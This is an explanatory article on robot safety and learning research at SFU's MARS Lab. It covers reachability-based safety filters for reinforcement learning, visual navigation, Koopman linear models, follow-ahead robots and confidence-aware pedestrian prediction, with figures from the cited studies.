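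Leung and colleagues suggest adding the missing steering limits to the model, which would give it eight or nine dimensions. With nine grid points in each added dimension, the 70-hour calculation would take at least 26 days for eight dimensions and about eight months for nine.

The guarantee also assumes that the two cars have the same long-run limits on power, steering and grip. A faster car could eventually catch X1 from anywhere, so the guarantee could then cover only a limited time. The researchers acknowledge that absolute safety on a crowded road may not be realistic. They suggest that a value function could help the car choose a slow or glancing collision when it may be unable to avoid one.

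### Safety filters for robots that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, so early in training a robot may drive into walls. A trained controller can also make mistakes in situations it rarely met during training. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that learned controllers generally lack built-in safety guarantees. Engineers can add a safety filter, also called a shield, which overrides the controller only when its action would be unsafe. In the simplest version, the filter checks whether the proposed action would keep the robot in the region where V is positive. If not, it substitutes the best avoidance action, as the switching controller did in the Stanford tests.

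A filter of this kind needs a model of the robot, but people often use learning because they lack an accurate one. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Chen's group, starts from an approximate model. Its filter adapts to the model's safety-relevant errors around a particular state, becoming more conservative to allow for them.

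The braking car shows why local adaptation helps. Suppose it needs 12.5 metres to stop on most of a wet road but 16.7 on one icy stretch. A filter with a single fixed bound has to keep the car 16.7 metres from every wall or risk a crash on the ice. A local bound can require the longer distance only on the ice. But a filter can adapt only to a mismatch it has some evidence of, so the first time the car reaches the ice is still dangerous.

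The method works with any off-policy learning algorithm, meaning one that can learn from actions it did not choose itself. This suits a filter, which replaces some of the robot's actions during training. Lu and colleagues trained a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, in the real world and report that it learned safely "with minimal human intervention". This is useful because somebody usually has to fetch and reset a robot after a crash. The test was much easier than X1's, since a Turtlebot is slow and does little damage in a collision. Lu and colleagues promise "safer learning", which is more modest than FaSTrack's guarantee.

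Tomlin's group had earlier proposed, in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, a filter that revises its safety analysis as data comes in. The filter can loosen its restrictions as well as tighten them, so a robot that is restricted too much at first can move more freely as it gathers data.

The analysis is difficult to update fast enough. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, updating the safe set of a ten-dimensional drone model still took 3.3 minutes on average after all the improvements. In *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues (2026) start the reachability calculation from an approximate function that may be unsafe, and correct that function while the robot operates. One of those colleagues, Herbert, co-authored FaSTrack with Chen.

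A shield can also adapt to hidden properties of the robot or its surroundings. Kwon (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, tested such a shield in simulation. The shield balanced reward and safety better than the methods it was compared with, including under conditions absent from its training.

### The effect of a filter on learning

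In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that an ideal filter does not make robots learn worse in the long run. This answers a common objection that a filter may block the actions that would have earned the most reward. A controller that takes no account of the filter may also keep proposing unsafe actions, so that the robot jerks back and forth between the controller's actions and the filter's. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues cite the Stanford driving paper among those that reported this problem.

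Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the controller proposes action a in state s. An ideal filter has two properties:

- φ(s, a) is always safe, meaning that the robot can stay out of danger forever afterwards.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The second property means that the filter leaves any controller that only takes safe actions unchanged, so the best safe controller earns the same reward with or without the filter. The first property means that any controller combined with the filter is a safe controller, so it cannot earn more than the best one. The highest reward a robot can learn to earn with the filter on therefore equals the highest that any safe controller can earn, although a controller that accepts occasional crashes might earn more.

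The theorem requires every training run to start in a state from which the robot can stay safe. The robot's dynamics, the rewards and the filter must not change over time. The learning algorithm must converge, but the theorem gives no estimate of how long that takes. The robot must also train with the filter on and keep it on afterwards, so the theorem doesn't cover a filter added to a finished controller.

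Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks, reaching a goal among pillars and driving fast around a circle inside four walls. The car's observations had more than 40 dimensions, far too many for a grid, so they trained neural networks to approximate an ideal filter. One version used only the learned value function. It allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two standard learning methods without a filter. The other version simulated each proposed action and allowed it only if the car could then come to a safe stop. This version had no violations in five training runs on each task.

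With either filter, the final reward was at least as high as with the standard methods. On the circle task, the stopping check also led to faster learning and the highest final reward. A likely reason is that the car spent less of its training on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

The theorem does not directly apply to the filter from Chen's group. That filter changes as it adapts, and it is more conservative, so it may block some safe actions. A robot that trains with it can do no better than the best behaviour the filter allows.

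How much this reduces performance depends on the task. A braking car whose filter wrongly assumes a wet road can still get close to the wall by slowing down, because at 1 metre per second it needs only 12.5 centimetres to stop. It loses some time but can still finish its task. The FaSTrack drone's margin is fixed, so it could not fly through a 1.5-metre gap at any speed.

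## Learning robots and robots among people at the MARS Lab

A safety filter corrects a learned controller's choices after the controller makes them. Chen's lab at SFU has also tried to improve the choices themselves by building what engineers already know about robots into the learning. According to Simon Fraser University's *Multi-Agent Robotic Systems (MARS) Lab*, the lab centres on combining traditional analytical methods with modern data-driven ones. Its research areas are robotic safety, reinforcement learning, visual navigation and inferring people's intentions.

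Anjian Li recalls in his thesis that he and Xubo Lyu were the lab's first two members. Li led the early work on visual navigation, and Lyu later led a project on making complicated motion easier to control.

Several SFU colleagues brought expertise from other fields. Angelica Lim worked with Chen on the prize-winning Gesture2Vec, which groups similar gestures before generating new ones. She and Chen have also written papers on predicting where people will walk. Richard Vaughan had already worked on a robot that stays in front of its user, and Ke Li contributed a fast way to generate plans.

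### Reachability as a teacher

In a 2019 framework by Somil Bansal, Varun Tolani and others, a neural network takes a camera image and outputs a waypoint, which is a nearby position and heading for the robot to aim for. Conventional software plans a smooth path to the waypoint and steers the robot along it, and the cycle repeats with a new image. The network learns by imitating an expert program that has the full map of the training building. The original expert scored waypoints by their distance from the goal and from the nearest obstacle.

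Li, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Robust Supervision for Learning-Based Visual Navigation Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, used reachability to build a better expert. It computes two value functions of the robot's position, speed and heading. V_R is the time the robot needs to reach the goal, and V_C is the time until it collides with something if it does its best not to. Both assume a worst-case disturbance that can push the robot at 5 centimetres per second and turn it by about 9 degrees per second. This disturbance stands for the mistakes that the network will make later. The cost of a state is

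J = V_R + 30 (V_max − V_C),

where V_max is an upper limit on V_C. One more second before a collision is therefore worth 30 seconds of travel, until V_C reaches the limit. The expert tries a grid of waypoints ahead of the robot, discards those it cannot reach within its speed and turning limits, and picks the one whose path has the lowest total cost.

Li and colleagues trained networks on 150,000 examples from 3D scans of two real buildings. They tested the networks in a third building, on 200 tasks with narrow openings. For comparison, they trained end-to-end networks, which output acceleration and turning rate directly.

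| Expert | Network's output | Success | Average time when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability with disturbance | Waypoint | 63.8% | 21.0 s |
| Distance-based | Waypoint | 52.3% | 18.8 s |
| Reachability without disturbance | Waypoint | 49.2% | 16.2 s |
| Distance-based | Direct control | 31.7% | 25.6 s |
| Reachability with disturbance | Direct control | 8.0% | 19.6 s |

The improvement depends on the disturbance. Without it, the reachability expert did slightly worse than the distance-based one, because it passed so close to obstacles that a small error by the network caused a collision. The disturbance made the expert keep to the middle of doorways. The end-to-end networks did worse with the reachability expert, probably because its steering is subtler and so harder to imitate.

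The team also ran the networks on a Turtlebot 2 in three parts of SFU, without further training. Each time, the network with the reachability expert got through the doorways and reached the goal, while the one with the distance-based expert hit a wall at full speed. Three routes are a small test, and in simulation even the best network failed more than a third of its tasks. It had no memory of earlier images, so it struggled whenever it had to turn back and try another way. The method also gives no guarantee, since Li and colleagues chose the size of the disturbance by experiment and the network can make errors larger than that.

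### Making complicated motion linear

Control theory has efficient solutions for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the control, but most robots are not linear. In 1931 the mathematician B. O. Koopman laid the foundation for using linear rules to describe a nonlinear system by adding extra quantities, possibly infinitely many.

For example, suppose that at each step x becomes 0.9x and y becomes 0.5y + x². The x² term makes the system nonlinear. Adding w = x² as a third quantity makes all the rules linear, because w becomes 0.81w and y becomes 0.5y + w.

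Real robots rarely have such a convenient set of quantities, so researchers train a neural network to find an approximate one. The network turns an observation into a list of features z, which change according to

z_next = A z + B u,

where u is the control and A and B are learned matrices. A standard method, the linear quadratic regulator, then computes the best control from A, B and two sets of weights. One set, Q, penalises unwanted values of the features, and the other, R, penalises large control efforts.

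Earlier researchers first trained the model to predict well and then designed the controller. Small prediction errors could ruin the control, and engineers had to choose Q by hand for features with no physical meaning. In *Task-Oriented Koopman-Based Control with Contrastive Encoder*, Lyu, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead train the features, matrices and weights together by reinforcement learning. The main objective is to do the task well, and accurate prediction is secondary. Another secondary objective, a contrastive one, trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of one observation and different features to different observations.

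They tested the method in simulation on swinging a pole upright on a cart, on the same task from camera images, and on making an 18-dimensional cheetah run. On all three it came within 10% of a reference cost that they treated as optimal. The two-stage method found no reasonable controller for the cheetah or the image task. On the simplest task, the rewards at different levels of model error were:

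| Model error | Two-stage method | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.0001 | 188 | 872 |
| About 0.001 | 108 | 847 |
| About 0.01 | 64 | 784 |

Each method measures error in its own features, so the rows are not exactly comparable, but the gap in reward is large. An experiment with the cheetah also suggests that a more accurate model does not always give better control. Doubling the features from 50 to 100 cut the model error from 0.86 to 0.05, but the reward fell from 464 to 235.

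On the cart, the method did about as well as CURL, a reinforcement learning method that uses an ordinary neural network as its controller and scored 841. The advantage of the linear model is that engineers can analyse it. A standard calculation showed that the control could influence only six dimensions of the 50-feature model. When Lyu and colleagues retrained the model with six features, it still scored 834, but with four it scored 254. In a 2023 talk at the University of Waterloo, Chen presented learned linear models as a way to make reinforcement learning more interpretable, according to the abstract in *Waterloo. AI Seminar* (2023).

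The team also trained a controller on 40 simulated runs and used it unchanged on a small TurtleBot 3, which drove along a narrow curved path using a laser scanner. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs more testing on hardware. It also lacks an equivalent of FaSTrack's tracking error bound, because it does not limit how far the real robot can depart from the learned linear model.

### Staying in front of a walking person

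People with a robot behind them often look back to check on it, so the front is the better place for a shopping cart, a motorised suitcase or a robotic guide dog. A robot can follow a person from behind with two simple controllers, one that keeps the person in the centre of its view and one that keeps the distance constant. But a robot in front has to predict where the person is going, and if it guesses wrong at a turn, it ends up beside or behind them.

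Payam Nikdel, Rakesh Shrestha and Vaughan built a follow-ahead robot in 2018 that predicted the person's path by assuming roughly straight motion. *LBGP* (Nikdel, Vaughan and Chen, 2020) replaced this prediction with reinforcement learning and left the driving to a classical planner. The system records the robot's and the person's relative positions five times a second. The learned part uses the last ten records to choose a short-term goal near the person. The planner then drives the robot there smoothly, treating the person as a moving obstacle.

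During training, the robot earned the most reward for being 1.5 metres directly ahead of the person. The simulated person first walked in straight lines, then in circles, then along random curves, and finally along paths the researchers had drawn with a joystick. Without this gradual increase in difficulty, the robot learned more slowly and reached a lower reward.

Nikdel and colleagues compared the method with the 2018 system and with an end-to-end version that set the robot's speed and turning rate directly. They tested all three on a real TurtleBot 2, with a person walking straight, in an S shape and through a U-turn, from four starting positions for each path. The new method, with its learned goals, earned the highest reward in 11 of the 12 cases. The 2018 system did best in the remaining case, where the person walked straight, which suits its assumption. In all eight cases with curves,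 the 2018 system earned a negative reward and the new method a positive one.

The end-to-end version had done fairly well in simulation but failed in eight of the 12 real cases, colliding with the person or drifting away. The real robot responded to commands differently from the simulated one, and the planner could compensate for the difference. In an undated SFU profile, Chen described this as a general problem, saying the lab often finds differences between simulation and the real world and then has to refine its methods.

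The tests were still much easier than working in a shop, because the area had no obstacles and a motion capture system supplied the positions. The robot also had trouble getting ahead of someone walking straight when it started behind them, and its reward in that case was negative.

Later work addressed some of these limits. *STPOTR* (2022) predicts the person's body pose as well as their path, and replaces motion capture with a camera, though the camera is not mounted on the robot. *An MCTS-DRL Based Obstacle and Occlusion Avoidance Methodology in Robotic Follow-Ahead Applications* (2023) also accounts for obstacles. Its method searches a tree of possible moves for a goal where the robot will neither hit anything nor lose sight of the person.

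### Predicting where people will walk

The follow-ahead system of 2020 predicts a person's movement implicitly, through its learned goals. A robot crossing a busy room needs an explicit forecast, and the worst-case approach of the Stanford driving tests would not work well there. At a typical walking speed of 1.42 metres per second, a person can cover 4.3 metres in three seconds. Someone standing in the middle of a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room could reach almost any spot in that time, so a robot that avoided every possible position would hardly be able to move.

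The alternative is to estimate how likely each position is and how much to trust that estimate. Jaime Fisac, Andrea Bajcsy and others at Berkeley, including Herbert and Tomlin, developed this idea in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018). In one test, a person walked around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about. A robot that lowered its confidence when the person behaved unexpectedly kept a safer distance than robots with fixed confidence.

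Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, made this kind of forecast fast enough for several people at once. Their model assumes that each person is walking to one of several known places. The probability that a person at position z makes the move u is

P(u) = exp(β Q(z, u, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(z, u′, g)),

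where g is the person's goal, Q is how useful the move is for reaching it, and the sum covers all possible moves u′. The number β expresses confidence in the model. If β is high, the person almost always makes the most useful move, and if β is near zero, all moves are about equally likely.

Suppose a shopper can step towards the till or away from it, and that Q is 2 lower for stepping away. The robot starts with equal probabilities for β = 1.5 and β = 0.1. The probability of a step away is about 5% if β = 1.5 and 45% if β = 0.1. If the shopper steps away, Bayes' rule raises the probability of β = 0.1 from 50% to 90%. The chance that the next step is towards the till falls from 75% to 59%, so the forecast spreads out and the robot leaves more room. The real system updates the probabilities for β and the person's goal together.

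Working through every combination of position, move, goal and β takes too long, so Lu and colleagues simulate 8,192 walkers, or particles, for each person. Each particle draws a goal and a β according to the current beliefs, then takes random steps with the probabilities above. The forecast is the share of particles in each part of the room. Because the particles do not affect one another, a graphics processor can move them all at once.

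A ten-step forecast for one person took 0.008 seconds. The reported 300-fold speed-up is relative to unoptimised Python code on an ordinary processor. Compiling the code made it 11 times as fast on the same processor, and running the compiled code on the graphics processor sped it up by a further factor of about 29. Lu and colleagues point out that even the unoptimised version would be much faster than the full calculation without particles.

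They then had a wheeled robot patrol the 9.6-by-5.4-metre room while people walked between goals unknown to the robot. A fixed camera tracked the people, and the forecasts covered the next three seconds. With five people and a planner that searched for a whole route, the system made 11 forecasts a second and the robot averaged 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a planner that planned only a few seconds ahead, the system made 45 forecasts a second and the robot reached 1.1 metres per second. Earlier demonstrations of this approach had involved slow robots and at most two people.

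At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts of where several people might move covered most of the free space. The team solved this by assuming that anyone the camera detected as standing still would not move fast. This presumably makes the robot slower to respond when such a person suddenly starts moving.

The experiments also had near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and differences between the model and reality. They suggest adding a method such as FaSTrack, which would account for the robot's deviations from its path but not for wrong forecasts. Some forecasts passed through obstacles. People also changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not account for. The experiments did not include a competing prediction method, so they are better evidence that the system is fast than that it makes people safer.

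### Faster plans and checked data

The robot also has to choose its own path quickly. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a plan through many small corrections, can produce varied and realistic paths but are slow. *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Real-time Generative Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that generates each plan in a single step. During training, the network produces several candidates for each recorded path and is adjusted so that only the closest one matches it better. If some people pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the network therefore learns both options instead of a useless average.

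On simulated running and hopping tasks, the method scored about as well as a standard diffusion planner and made 54 plans a second, compared with the diffusion planner's two. Lee and colleagues also tested it on 500 scenes with recorded pedestrians, counting any approach within half a metre as a collision. A conventional planner collided in 10% of the scenes when it started from a straight line, and in 4.6% when it started from the network's plans. At a stricter distance of 0.7 metres, starting from a diffusion model's plans led to collisions in 8.8% of the scenes, against 10.2% with the network's plans, but took more than 100 times as long. The recorded pedestrians could not step aside, so real collision rates might be lower. In tests with a real robot among one to four people, the planner ran up to 50 times a second on the onboard processor.

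Agand and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Static Datasets*, study robots that must learn from a fixed set of recordings because practising would be too dangerous. Their method trains a simulator on the recordings and uses it to generate extra experience. It then keeps only the experience that passes three checks:

- It resembles the recorded data.
- Small changes to the input do not change the predicted outcome much.
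- The simulator gives similar predictions when random parts of its network are switched off.

Removing the first check lowered the average score the most, by 61%, compared with 2% for the second and 6% for the third. The full method helped most with recordings of random behaviour, where it scored 23.0 against 18.7 for the method it builds on. With expert recordings it did slightly worse, 102.4 against 106.1. The gain on random data may come partly from the simulator, which Agand and Chen also trained on expert and intermediate recordings. They ran all the tests in simulation, and they note that the method cannot recover information about the world that is missing from the recordings.

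Chen's recent work also includes perception. *Glass Segmentation with Fusion of Learned and General Visual Features* (Ojala, Ellison and Chen, 2026) is about finding glass surfaces in camera images, which is hard because glass has no consistent appearance of its own.

### Public statements

In interviews, Chen has mostly talked about the physical safety of robots near people. He told Aviles in 2021 that the use of robots was "still limited by the lack of safety", and that researchers needed to find the balance between "being safe enough and being too safe". The 2026 prediction tests had problems with both too little and too much caution. Chen also said that robots should choose actions by considering how people will react to them. The prediction model does not yet account for these reactions, although Lu and colleagues observed them.

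Chen accepts that some people trust robots more than others, but he wants both trust and scepticism to be informed. The Koopman work could help specialists decide how far to trust a robot, since it lets them check whether a learned model is stable and which of its features the controller can affect.

In January 2024 he told Teja that he hoped to develop shopping carts that stay in front of customers, and robots that can share schools and malls with people. In Amii's podcast *Approximately Correct Live* (2025), recorded at a conference, he described the follow-ahead robot as luggage that leads its owner through an airport. He said that roads have clear traffic rules, but the rules for moving through a hallway or lobby are "kind of difficult to write down". His answer is to combine rules with learning from data, as in the follow-ahead robot, which learns where to go and uses a planner to drive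 there.

Chen also told Amii that robots need to recognise when they are in an unfamiliar situation. Agand and Chen's checks do this for simulated experience, and β does it for people's movements. But β measures confidence in the model of the person and does not separately account for camera tracking errors, which Lu and colleagues partly blame for the near-misses.
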